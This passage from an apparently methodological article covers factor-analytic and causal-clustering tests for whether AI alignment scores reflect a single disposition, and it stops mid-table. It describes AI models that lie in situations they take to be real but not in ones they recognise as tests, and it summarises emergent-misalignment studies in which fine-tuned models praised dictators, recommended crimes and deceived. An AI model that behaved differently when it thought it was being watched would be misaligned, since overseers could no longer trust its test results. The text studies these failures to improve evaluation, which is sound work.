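Silva tried the method on two small data sets. The first had 11 indicators of industrialisation and democracy for 75 countries. Every arrow from a latent variable to an indicator matched the standard diagram, but several double-headed arrows were missing. The second had 204 observations of 12 questionnaire items on self-esteem, depression and impulsiveness. The method found no latent variable for impulsiveness, because two of its three items hardly correlated with anything else, and it assigned one self-esteem item to the wrong latent variable.

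### What the searches assume

The searches assume that each indicator depends roughly linearly on its latent variable. Spirtes (2013), in *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models*, tested violations of this assumption by running BuildPureClusters on simulated data with five latent variables and five indicators for each. With 1,000 observations, the algorithm found an average of 4.78 clusters when the indicators were linear, but only 0.72 when each indicator also depended slightly on the cube of its latent variable. With 100 observations, the average fell less, from 3.89 to 2.65, presumably because slight curvature is hard to detect in a small sample. The clusters it did find were still mostly pure, so curvature mainly made the algorithm miss clusters. Curved relations between the latent variables themselves had little adverse effect.

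The searches also assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects do not cancel out by accident. Suppose larger AI models recognise harmful requests better but are also more inclined to help, and the two effects on refusal are equally strong. Size and refusal would then be uncorrelated, even though size affects refusal in both ways. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a tetrad close to zero will also mislead a search unless the sample is very large. Spirtes notes that this can happen when correlations are close to 0 or 1. To avoid it, he discarded simulated data sets with any correlation below 0.09 or above 0.9, so his accuracy figures come from favourable data.

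Finally, the searches assume that no indicator causes a latent variable. Silva and Scheines call this the measurement assumption and say that it generally cannot be tested empirically. This assumption rules out causal-formative indicators, so neither FOFC nor BuildPureClusters can identify an indicator as formative.

### What a search does with formative indicators

FOFC usually leaves causal-formative indicators out of its clusters. For example, the earlier MIMIC model of willingness to cooperate with oversight has three causes and two effects. No set of four of these five indicators has three vanishing tetrads, so FOFC would find no clusters.

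If the evaluator adds another effect of that willingness, the three effects form a pure triple and the search still excludes the causes. Suppose two of the causes are uncorrelated, each correlates at 0.35 with each effect, and the effects correlate with one another at 0.49. For two causes and two effects, one product of correlations is 0 × 0.49 = 0 and the other two are each 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12.

If the table contains only the effects and a single cause, the search puts them all in the same cluster, because the cause's tetrads with three effects all vanish. Adding a second cause would usually reveal the mistake.

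The result is different if the evaluator has several indicators of each trained behaviour. With three refusal scores, three over-refusal scores and three sycophancy scores, a search should find three clusters, one for each behaviour. Wang notes that FOFC draws no causal arrows between latent variables. The clusters would therefore be the same whether the behaviours cause a broader alignment disposition, result from one, or are only correlated.

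If an indicator drops out, that doesn't prove it is formative, and neither does a failed tetrad test. The evaluator can draw a diagram for each possible explanation, then use new data to compare the tetrads the diagrams imply.

### Methods with weaker assumptions

Some newer methods allow observed variables to cause latent ones. Geneticists need them because a shared structure in the cell can control the activity of a group of genes, and those genes can then affect the structures that control other groups. Similarly, a trained habit of refusing could contribute to a broader disposition.

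Other methods allow each indicator to have more than one latent cause. A vanishing tetrad means a 2×2 table of covariances has rank 1, so its rows are proportional. If two latent variables account for all the correlation between two sets of three indicators, the 3×3 table of covariances between the sets has rank at most 2, so its determinant is zero. Spirtes calls this a sextad constraint. It holds even if all six indicators depend on both latent variables, a structure in which FOFC would usually find nothing.

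*Causal Clustering for 2-Factor Measurement Models* (Kummerfeld, Ramsey and colleagues, 2014) introduces FindTwoFactorClusters, a search for groups of items that share two latent causes. It could suit benchmarks whose scores each depend on a general factor and a narrower one, as in the bifactor structure that Hardy and colleagues preferred for the Open LLM Leaderboard. But the search tests sextads, and there are many more of them than tetrads. With 37 indicators there are about 2.3 million sets of six, and each can be split into two sets of three in ten ways. For scores with only a few values, the 2025 permutation test for ranks could replace the usual tests in such a search.

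Independent-noise methods use more than the covariances, and can sometimes distinguish a cause from an effect. Suppose x1 is a cause of η and takes the values 1 and −1 equally often. Everything else that affects η adds another 1 or −1, independently of x1. The indicators x2 and x3 equal η plus a little noise. The combination x2 − 2x1 is then uncorrelated with x3 but not independent of it. The combination is near 0 when x3 is near 2 or −2, and near 2 or −2 when x3 is near 0.

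If x1 were instead an effect of η with a loading of one, the combination uncorrelated with x3 would be x2 − x1. This difference contains only the noise in x1 and x2, so it is fully independent of x3. An independence test can therefore distinguish the two cases, although tetrad tests cannot.

The method fails if all the variables are normally distributed, because uncorrelated combinations of normal variables are also independent. It helps that alignment scores are often far from normal, but a ceiling on the scores can also create the kind of dependence the method tests for. Detecting that dependence takes more data than estimating a correlation. *Causal discovery of 1-factor measurement models in linear latent variable models* gives conditions under which an analyst can recover a pure linear model without knowing the distribution of the data.

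### Accuracy with few observations

Silva and Scheines simulated linear datasets with normally distributed noise and ran an improved version of BuildPureClusters on them. Each row below averages 20 simulations in which every indicator was pure.

| Indicators per latent variable | Observations | Latent variables missed | Indicators missed | Kept indicators in the wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
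| 3 | 200 | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 200 | 2% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2% | 15% | 1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

With 200 observations, the algorithm often left out good indicators but seldom put one in the wrong cluster. Spirtes found that with 100 observations, about 91% of the indicators in an average cluster belonged together, and the cluster contained about 78% of the indicators it should have had.

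Adding indicators can help more than adding observations. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* tested an earlier algorithm on five latent variables. With three indicators per latent variable, the algorithm missed 42% of the latent variables at 1,000 observations and 28% at 5,000. With four indicators each, it missed none at 1,000. A single wrong decision can eliminate a cluster of three indicators, while a cluster of four can lose one and still have three left. An evaluator should therefore write at least four scenario families for each suspected disposition.

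The same simulations give a reason to also run an ordinary factor analysis. When all relations were linear, factor analysis made almost no errors if the analyst added factors until the model fitted and then assigned each indicator to the factor with its highest loading. When the latent variables had curved relations, factor analysis found no acceptable model, but the tetrad search still found about 80% of the latent variables.

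Alignment data sets, such as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' scores for 134 AI models, are at or below the small end of the sample sizes in these simulations. The Tetrad manual's *FOFC* chapter lists a setting for the equivalent sample size, which an evaluator can lower to allow for model families. According to the same chapter, FOFC is sensitive to weak loadings and highly correlated factors, and alignment data are likely to have both. Rank correlations are unlikely to help with coarse scores, since Wang found that they made FOFC less accurate in almost every comparison at 500 observations.

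Silva and Scheines reanalysed a questionnaire study with about as many rows as the safety data, in which 127 social work students answered 61 questions on stress, well-being and religious coping. They ran the search ten times on the same answers, changing only the order of the questions. On average, the search kept 18.2 questions and grouped them into 5.5 clusters. Four runs put no questions in a cluster on the wrong topic, five misplaced one question, and one misplaced two. But the clusters within a topic changed from run to run. For example, two of the coping questions shared a cluster in one run but not in another.

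Ten runs of the search on 335 students' answers to 20 questions about exam anxiety all gave the same three clusters. Earlier researchers had found two factors, "emotionality" and "worry". The largest cluster closely matched emotionality, and the other two split worry into thoughts about success or failure and a sense of defeating oneself. The search dropped eight of the 20 questions.

### Thousands or trillions of tests

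The number of foursomes grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of indicators. Thirty-seven indicators form 66,045 foursomes. If one latent variable caused all 37 and the evaluator tested each foursome at the 5% level, about 3,300 would fail by chance. The safety data contain 5,067 usable items, which form about 27 trillion foursomes. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take more than ten months.

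Chance failures are a serious problem for FOFC because a pure triple has to pass with every possible fourth indicator. With 37 indicators, that means 34 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false rejection, a pure triple would pass them all only 17% of the time. At the 0.1% level, it would pass 97% of the time, but a single tetrad would have to be 3.3 standard errors from zero to count as a violation. The tetrad that exposes the certificate score is only 3.0 standard errors from zero with 134 AI models, so the search would miss it more often than not.

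BuildPureClusters has a similar problem. Silva and Scheines count 210 sets of six among ten pure indicators of one latent variable, and a single false rejection in any of these sets could split the indicators. Their improved version starts with a stricter rule, separating two groups of three indicators only if the tetrads separate all nine pairs across the groups. Without this step, the algorithm wrongly split an average of 1.3 clusters per data set in one set of simulations. They also tried limiting the expected share of false rejections, but this removed far too many indicators when there were few variables and left impure ones in when there were many.

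The simplest remedy is to group the items by content before searching, since thirty scenario families have only 27,405 sets of four. The evaluator should keep each family narrow, because one that mixes requests for malware with requests to fabricate statistics would behave like the certificate score, and the search would drop it.

Another precaution is to search for clusters in one half of the AI models and run a confirmatory tetrad test of those clusters in the other half, keeping each model family within one half. The second step involves few tests, so chance failures are less of a problem. But each step has a smaller sample, and with 67 independent AI models in each half, the certificate tetrad is only about 2.1 standard errors from zero.

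The evaluator can also rerun the search a few hundred times, each time drawing whole families of AI models at random with replacement and shuffling the order of the indicators. If two indicators are in the same cluster in 95% of the runs, their grouping doesn't depend on a few AI models or on the indicators' order. The grouping could still come from a judge that scores both indicators, because that judge's errors are present in every resample.

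## Explanations that correlations alone cannot separate

A cluster of indicators can survive resampling and pass a tetrad test on new AI models without reflecting a disposition. The deception benchmark with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 passes perfectly because its three products of correlations all equal 0.168. A single disposition would produce that pattern, but so could habits that strengthen one another, many small habits that the scenarios trigger in different combinations, or a common cause that isn't a disposition, such as model size.

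### Habits that influence one another

Lakes with cleaner water tend to have a wider variety of life. Van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017) point out in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* that biologists don't explain this by an underlying "lake health". Clean water supports more species, and more life improves the water. A factor analysis of lakes would still produce a general factor, as it does for any table in which all the correlations are positive.

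Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, apply this idea, which they call mutualism, to intelligence. Each mental ability grows towards its own limit, K_i, and gets a boost from the other abilities. Setting the growth rate in their equation to zero gives the final strength of ability i:

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

The sum covers all the other abilities, and M_ij is the boost ability i gets from each point of ability j. Suppose four honest habits develop this way during training. Their limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each habit gains 0.1 points for every point of each other habit. Their final strengths then correlate at 0.27. All the tetrads vanish, and a single factor with loadings of 0.52 fits perfectly. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a model with equal interactions and a factor model with equal loadings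 always imply the same covariance matrix.

A network model for continuous scores bases its links on partial correlations. The partial correlation of two indicators is the correlation that remains after removing what the other indicators predict. In the deception example, the partial correlations run from 0.10 to 0.40. A network with links of those strengths reproduces all six ordinary correlations exactly, so correlations alone could not distinguish the two explanations, even with data from an unlimited number of AI models.

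Pass-or-fail items have a similar equivalence. The Ising model links items directly, so that passing one makes passing the items linked to it more or less likely. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that this model gives every pattern of answers exactly the same probability as a model with several latent variables does. *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) finds three mathematically equivalent forms of the model, each with its own causal explanation. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) describes these explanations as a common cause, a common effect and reciprocal effects.

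A network produces the same correlations as a single factor only if it links every pair of indicators, with strengths that follow a strict pattern. If links are missing, the equivalent factor model generally needs several factors. For example, suppose each of four habits influences only the next one in a chain, and neighbours correlate at 0.6. The three tetrad products are then 0.36, 0.13 and 0.13, so the test would reject a single common cause.

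A network with a hub passes the tetrad test. Suppose a habit of flattery directly affects three other behaviours, correlating at 0.7 with each, and nothing else connects them. The three behaviours then correlate at 0.49 with one another, and all the products compared in the test equal 0.34. Partial correlations would reveal the hub, because the three behaviours are unrelated among AI models that flatter equally. But if the flattery score is slightly noisy, with a loading of 0.9 on the actual habit, holding the score fixed leaves a correlation of 0.15 between any two of the others. The data then look like the effects of a general disposition, although the common cause is a narrow habit.

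The clearest way to distinguish a network from a disposition is to change one behaviour and see whether the others change too. Training checkpoints provide weaker evidence. If changes in flattery regularly appear a few checkpoints before changes in the other behaviours, direct influence is more plausible than a disposition that changes them all at once.

### Many small, overlapping causes

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that test scores can look as if they share a general factor when they only share many small causes. He later called these causes "bonds" and left open what they were. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) works through the case of four tests. If test i draws on each bond with probability p_i, independently of the other tests, the expected correlation between tests i and j is √(p_i p_j). Both products of correlations in each tetrad are then √(p_1 p_2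 p_3 p_4), so the expected tetrads are zero.

The deception benchmark's correlations could also come from 100 unrelated small habits, such as checking a figure before quoting it or correcting a false premise. In this model, the four scenario families draw at random on 64, 49, 36 and 25 of the habits, and each score is the sum of the strengths of the habits involved. The first two families share 31.4 habits on average, so their expected correlation is 31.4/√(64 × 49) = 0.56. All six expected correlations match those from the single disposition, although only about three of the 100 habits affect all four families.

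The correlation of 0.56 typically varies between draws by about 0.04 with 100 habits and by about 0.004 with 10,000. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) states that Thomson's model can come arbitrarily close to the correlations of a factor model. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works. The factor analyst Raymond Cattell recalled feeling "something near panic" when he first learned of Thomson's result.

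Tredoux thinks the panic over Thomson's argument was unnecessary. Thomson claimed that the laws of chance alone make the tetrad differences vanish, but the derivation also assumes that every bond can contribute to every test. Tredoux interprets the bonds as just general ability divided into parts.

Alignment benchmarks may also violate the assumption that each test draws on the bonds independently. Suppose the third and fourth families both involve numbers, and so share 15 habits instead of the expected 9. Their correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and one tetrad becomes 0.112, the same value as when the two families shared a biased judge. Evaluators usually write scenario families around related topics, so overlaps larger than chance are likely. Thomson's model is therefore a less natural explanation of a clean pass than it appears from the algebra.

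An evaluator can test the explanation by writing narrower scenarios. If each family drew on a quarter as many habits, the expected correlation between the first two would fall from 0.56 to 0.14. If a single disposition explained the correlations, narrower families should correlate about as strongly as before, provided they contain enough prompts and introduce no new peculiarities. Critics of Thomson's theory used a similar argument, citing some very narrow mental tests that depend strongly on the general factor, according to van der Maas and colleagues, who doubt that this evidence is robust.

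Researchers could also count overlaps. Depression and generalised anxiety disorder share insomnia, fatigue, poor concentration and physical agitation as diagnostic criteria. Van Bork and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.62 between the number of symptoms two disorders share and how strongly the disorders correlate in patients. Raters could similarly list what each alignment scenario requires of an AI model. If the overlaps predict the correlations between scenario families, small shared habits probably explain at least part of those correlations.

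*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* also suggests a geometric test. If there is one factor, the expected scores of all AI models lie on a straight line, but if there are many independent bonds, the scores can spread out in any direction. Evaluators can estimate expected scores by running the same prompts many times, which is hard to do with people. But the test works only if all variation outside the factor is random, because a stable habit that affects a single scenario family would also move AI models off the line.

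Predicting behaviour in a new situation depends on whether the correlations come from one disposition or many small habits. A disposition that drives behaviour in four scenario families may well drive it in a fifth. If many small habits are responsible, the prediction is reliable only to the extent that the new situation resembles the tested ones.

### Size and general capability

Larger language models do better on most tests, so size can act as a common cause of their scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 groups of reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Model size, measured by number of parameters, predicted 47% of the variation in that factor, although the factor analysis did not use size as an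 input.

Earlier studies had named similar factors after abilities. Kearns describes one study of 29 language models that found a "Comprehension" factor, which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Another study, of 591 models, found an "Artificial General Ability" factor, and size explained 25% of its variation. Kearns argues that such factors are largely proxies for model size.

The evidence suggests that model size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects the abilities and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve. This model had three main factors instead of one dominant factor. The three accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. A version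 with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change came from the curve rather than from including size.

A tetrad test on alignment scores can fail to distinguish the effect of model size from that of a disposition. Suppose four honesty scores each depend on size and on honesty, with loadings of 0.5 on both, and size and honesty are unrelated. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.50, so all the tetrads vanish even though there are two causes. Among AI models of equal size, the scores correlate at 0.33, whereas that correlation would be zero if size were the only common cause.

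An evaluator can therefore compare AI models of similar size, or of similar general capability, which also reflects differences in data and training. But if larger models really are more honest, matching on size removes some of the differences in honesty that the evaluator wants to study. A weaker correlation after matching doesn't show whether size explains the correlation instead of honesty or is one of the causes of honesty.

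### Safety training and test recognition

Separately trained habits can also correlate across AI models because some developers spend more on safety training than others. Looking only at AI models from one developer removes differences between companies. It doesn't remove changes in effort over time, so the evaluator should also compare models released close together. A better check is to add a type of dishonesty that no developer is likely to have trained against. A general disposition should affect it too, whereas separately trained habits should not. (If narrow training generalises to the new type, however, the check cannot show whether it did so through one disposition or through several overlapping habits.)

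If most AI models have had either thorough safety training or almost none, the common cause is closer to a category than to a scale. *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* describes latent class models for this case, in which membership in an unobserved group explains the responses. Two clusters of AI models, with little correlation between scores within each cluster, would suggest this explanation.

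AI models that would lie equally often in real use can score very differently if some are better at recognising tests, which was the alternative explanation to honesty in an earlier example. Suppose every AI model lies in 40% of the situations it takes to be real and never lies when it recognises a test. An AI model that recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests lies in 8% of them, and one that recognises 20% lies in 32%.

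More realistic scenarios would help to expose this. As AI models recognise fewer scenarios as tests, their rates of lying should all rise towards 40%, and the differences between them should shrink. If the differences reflect honesty instead, they should persist. Evaluators can also ask each model whether it thinks a scenario is a test, then compare models with similar recognition rates. This is less reliable, because a model that behaves strategically in tests may also answer that question strategically.

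### What differences between models show about one model

Faster typists often make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have practised more, but a single typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. The correlation across people is real, but a typist who relied on it to become more accurate would wrongly try typing faster.

Van der Maas and colleagues make a similar point about intelligence. One factor can describe how people differ in their test scores even if the brain has no single intelligence module. The amount of training may explain much of why some people play chess better than others, but it explains little about how anyone chooses a move.

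An honesty factor across AI models could likewise coexist with separate mechanisms inside each one. One mechanism might prevent fabricated statistics and another might prevent false statements in a draft, and scores for the two behaviors would correlate across models if developers strengthened both mechanisms together. Conversely, every AI model might have a single honesty mechanism of about equal strength. Honesty would then vary too little across models to make the scores correlate, and a tetrad test would not detect the mechanism.

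Safety claims are often about a single AI model. For example, an evaluator may want to infer that the model will be honest in a new situation because it was honest in the tested ones. Kistermann and colleagues recommend that psychologists do more research on individuals, measuring the same person on many occasions. The equivalent for AI is to give one model several hundred system prompts and test the correlations across them. An instruction to lie would make the model lie more in every scenario family, so the prompts should vary pressure and context without mentioning honesty.

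### What remains after a failed test

A clear failure of the tetrad test rules out a single common cause with linear effects and uncorrelated errors. Several explanations remain, and they predict different results in further tests.

If the scores reflect several separate traits, new scenario families written for one trait should form a pure cluster with the existing families for that trait. It is harder to determine how the traits relate to each other. In a higher-order model, a general disposition causes the narrower traits, which cause the scores. In a bifactor model, the general disposition affects the scores directly and is unrelated to the narrower traits.

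Van Bork and colleagues cite simulations in which measures of fit favoured the bifactor model even when a higher-order model had generated the data. Hardy and colleagues' preference for a bifactor structure on the Open LLM Leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about how a general factor relates to narrower ones. Changing a narrower trait without changing the general one would be more informative, because in a higher-order model all of that trait's scores should move in proportion to their loadings on it.

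If local dependence from a shared judge, answer format or template caused the failure, the tetrads should vanish when the evaluator removes the shared feature. In the earlier example, if the shared judge was the cause, having a different judge grade one of the two affected families would bring the tetrad of 0.112 to zero. If the tetrad stays at 0.112, the shared judge did not cause it.

**Curved relationships.** A percentage score has less room to rise near 100, so equal improvements in a trait can produce unequal improvements in the score. Kearns corrects for this with the transformation

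log((score − c)/(1 − score))

where c is the score expected from guessing. With c at zero, a rise from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 points and a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, although the second rise looks much smaller in percentages. If the tetrads vanish after the transformation, the curve is a plausible explanation of the failure. This particular transformation can't repair scores that rise and then fall as a propensity increases.

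**Selection of AI models.** Kearns warns that developers may release only language models that do well in internal testing. Suppose two scores are unrelated across all the language models that developers train, and developers release only the half with the higher total. Among the released models, the scores correlate at −0.47, because a model with one low score needs a high score on the other to be released. Selection can therefore hide a common cause or disturb the tetrads. Testing unreleased checkpoints would show whether the pattern exists before selection.

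**Formative parts.** Two or more causes of a construct usually make some tetrads nonzero, but a one-trait model can still fit them well. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, discuss nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people on parole, such as whether they had a high school diploma, a history of drug use, or plans to live with family. Earlier researchers had found that the facts fitted a Rasch model overall. This kind of model explains yes-or-no answers by one trait and the difficulty of each item, and the researchers interpreted the trait as the ability to complete parole without violations. Stenner and colleagues think the facts are more likely to be parts of a composite, and argue that only manipulation can settle the direction of cause. Giving someone a diploma might improve their prospects, but it wouldn't change their drug history.

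**No unified construct.** Measures can correlate without having a unified cause. Brauer, Day and Graham (2026), in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, call a label for such measures a "measurement fiction". They point out that reflective traits, formative constructs and fictions can all show adequate loadings, good fit and significant predictions. They then ran increasingly strict tests of self-control on survey data from 30 countries, the last of which checked whether supposedly interchangeable items identify the same individuals. The results ruled out a single reflective trait but could not show whether self-control is formative or a fiction.

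An evaluator could apply the same idea to alignment by checking whether different scenario families rank the same AI models worst. The comparison needs a baseline, because noisy indicators of one trait also disagree. Suppose 134 AI models are scored on two families, and the scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.56. Only about five of the 13 worst models on one family would be among the 13 worst on the other. An overlap well below five would count against a single trait with the assumed loadings.

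The evaluator can use Franke and colleagues' proportionality test to separate a causal-formative construct from a fiction. The test compares each part's effects on two outcomes. If the ratio of the two effects clearly differs from part to part, the parts don't act through a single "alignment" variable.

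## Testing with fine-tuning and other outside variables

Franke and colleagues' proportionality test has a counterpart for reflective indicators. If honesty is the only thing connecting a set of items to an outside variable, a change in that variable should go with changes in all the items, in fixed proportions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove this in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* and build two tests on it. The outside variable can be almost anything the evaluator has recorded besides the item scores, such as a training method or a later incident.

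Researchers often check that one factor fits a questionnaire, add up the answers, and then treat the total as a single thing that treatments can change and that has effects of its own. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt criticize this practice. They call a one-factor model *basic* if it merely fits the items, and *structural* if, in addition, outside causes affect the items only through the latent variable and the items themselves have no effects. A basic model can fit perfectly even if only one item influences the outcome, and the total would still predict the outcome because the items correlate.

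### Why the effects must be proportional

Let Z be the outside variable, and let E(x_i | z) be the average score on item i among observations with Z = z. In a structural model, Z says nothing more about an item once η is fixed. Averaging the reflective equation x_i = λ_i η + ε_i at two values of Z and subtracting gives

E(x_i | z) − E(x_i | z*) = λ_i [E(η | z) − E(η | z*)]

The bracket is the same for every item, so for any two items i and j

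[E(x_i | z) − E(x_i | z*)] / λ_i = [E(x_j | z) − E(x_j | z*)] / λ_j

Z doesn't have to cause η. For example, an evaluator could compare AI models that later caused an incident with those that didn't, and the gap on each item should still be proportional to that item's loading. Model size can influence both honesty and incidents, as long as it affects the items only through honesty. The equation also holds if a shared judge makes the items' errors correlate, provided those errors are unrelated to Z.

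When Z has only two values, its covariance with each item is proportional to the item's loading. Z then behaves like the fourth variable in a tetrad with three reflective indicators, so the theorem extends the tetrad condition to outside variables with any number of values.

### Testing with and without loadings

Suppose there are d items and Z has p levels, such as p different training sets. Comparing each other level with a reference level gives d(p − 1) differences. If the loadings are known, p − 1 shifts in a single latent variable must explain all of these differences, which leaves (d − 1)(p − 1) constraints to test.

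In practice, the analyst estimates the loadings from the covariances between items, which requires at least three items. The analyst then finds the shifts in η that best reproduce the group averages. The remaining discrepancy is compared with its sampling error, allowing for error in the estimated loadings. In large samples, the resulting statistic follows a chi-square distribution with (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom if the structural model is true.

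This test depends on accurate loadings. If two items share a judge, their estimated loadings will be too high, and the test may reject the structural model for that reason alone. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore give an alternative that estimates the proportions from the group differences. This uses d − 1 constraints and leaves (d − 1)(p − 2). Two items are enough, but Z needs at least three levels, because with two levels there is only one difference per item and some set of loadings will always fit.

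For example, suppose one training set raises two items by 0.60 and 0.30 compared with no training, and another raises them by 0.20 and 0.40. The second item moves half as much as the first under one training set and twice as much under the other. No pair of loadings can produce both results, so if the differences are larger than chance would explain, the evaluator can reject a single latent cause without knowing the loadings.

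### Life satisfaction and death

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7. The scale has a high Cronbach's alpha, and one factor explains much of the variation in the answers. In an earlier study of about 13,000 Americans, Kim and colleagues found that people in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as people in the bottom third, after adjusting for health, wealth, personality and many other factors.

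When Kim and colleagues analysed the five items separately, four had similar associations with mortality, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", showed no clear association (risk ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.16).

The test with estimated loadings compared the answers of people who died with those of people who survived. With 12,135 people, the statistic was 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). The test without loadings needed more than two groups, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt made four by combining death with whether people had exercised at least once a week some years earlier. With 10,362 people, the statistic was 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom. That rejection could come from exercise rather than death, but a structural model has to hold for both variables.

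The rejection means that no single quantity called life satisfaction can account for how all five items relate to death. It doesn't show that the individual items affect survival. There may be several latent variables, or a latent variable and some of the items may both have effects. The scale can still be useful, since its total can summarise how people feel about their lives. Dropping the item about regret might make the other four look structural for mortality, but they could still fail the test with another outcome or treatment.

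The structural assumption is also very strict. Thermometers in a bath would fail the test if Z were a hand warming one of them, even though water temperature drives their readings in normal use. A rejection is therefore most informative when the outside variable should act through the trait.

### Randomising the training of an AI model

An evaluator can copy an AI model and randomly assign the copies to different training sets, whereas researchers who study people can't randomly assign a variable such as death. Any systematic difference between the groups of copies must then come from the training.

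Suppose two honesty items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and fine-tuning on examples of candour raises the first by 0.60 standard deviations. If the training affects the items only through honesty, it must have raised honesty by 0.60/0.8 = 0.75, so the second item should rise by 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. If it rises by only 0.10, that counts against a single latent cause. Sühr and colleagues argue that claims about traits in AI models need tests that could refute them, and this is such a test because the second item could easily have risen by a different amount.

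The result is stronger evidence if the evaluator trains more copies. Two copies trained on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Suppose copies trained alike differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each item, independently for the two items. With ten copies trained on candour and ten on control data, the shortfall of 0.425 is about 2.4 standard errors, even if the loadings are known exactly. With three of each, it is only about 1.3. Asking each copy more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't show how a copy trained with another seed would score.

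The control copies should train on the same prompts with ordinary answers, for the same number of steps. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of candour with the effect of fine-tuning in general.

The loadings are another source of error. An evaluator would probably estimate them from released models, but they may differ among copies of one model. Sühr and colleagues discuss this problem as measurement invariance, the requirement that the same level of a trait produces the same distribution of scores in every group. The test without loadings avoids the problem, but it needs at least three training conditions, and these should differ in kind. Suppose a training set affects one habit twice as much as another, unrelated habit. If the evaluator varies only the share of this data in the training mix, the changes in the two habits may keep that ratio at every dose and pass the test.

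*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tunes models on 32 datasets, which would give an evaluator many levels of Z. Ten of the datasets each target a single failure in a specific domain, six contain harmless questions and answers, and 16 mix failures into ordinary training data at controlled fractions. The ten targeted datasets are probably more useful for a proportionality test than the 16 mixtures.

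Training can also change the correlations between items. The deception benchmark with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 passes the tetrad test. Suppose half of all developers adopt a new training method that raises the first two scores by one standard deviation and doesn't change the other two. This adds 0.25 to the covariance of the first two scores, and one tetrad goes from zero to 0.81 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.075. A benchmark that passed the test last year could therefore fail it when applied to newer models.

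### Emergent misalignment

The closest experiments to this design study *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

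A single rate of misaligned answers shows that the effect spreads beyond code, but testing whether the changes are proportional to the loadings requires a separate score for each behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on their own set of 240 prompts. A single cause could produce these unequal rises if the loadings are also unequal. With one comparison and no loadings, the evaluator cannot tell whether it did.

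Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two seeds. Only two of the models showed the effect with both seeds. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant.

Comparisons between training sets are more informative. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every training set made the model broadly misaligned, but in different ways. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended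 illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong advice. The test without loadings would detect this kind of pattern, but Wang and colleagues did not run such a test.

Fine-tuning also affects individual questions unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They conclude that the training data also affects which questions get bad answers. This makes a single cause with fixed loadings less plausible, but they did not check whether the training sets differed only in the overall strength of their effect.

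### Eight behaviours and thirteen training sets

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, come closest to a proportionality check. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviours, with about 400 prompts for each. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

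shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls, so the bad answers caused most of the change. Here are the average shifts in three behaviours for the seven models that changed noticeably. The last column is the deception shift divided by the anti-human sentiment shift.

| Starting model | Anti-human sentiment | Abusive content | Deception | Ratio |
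|---|---|---|---|---|
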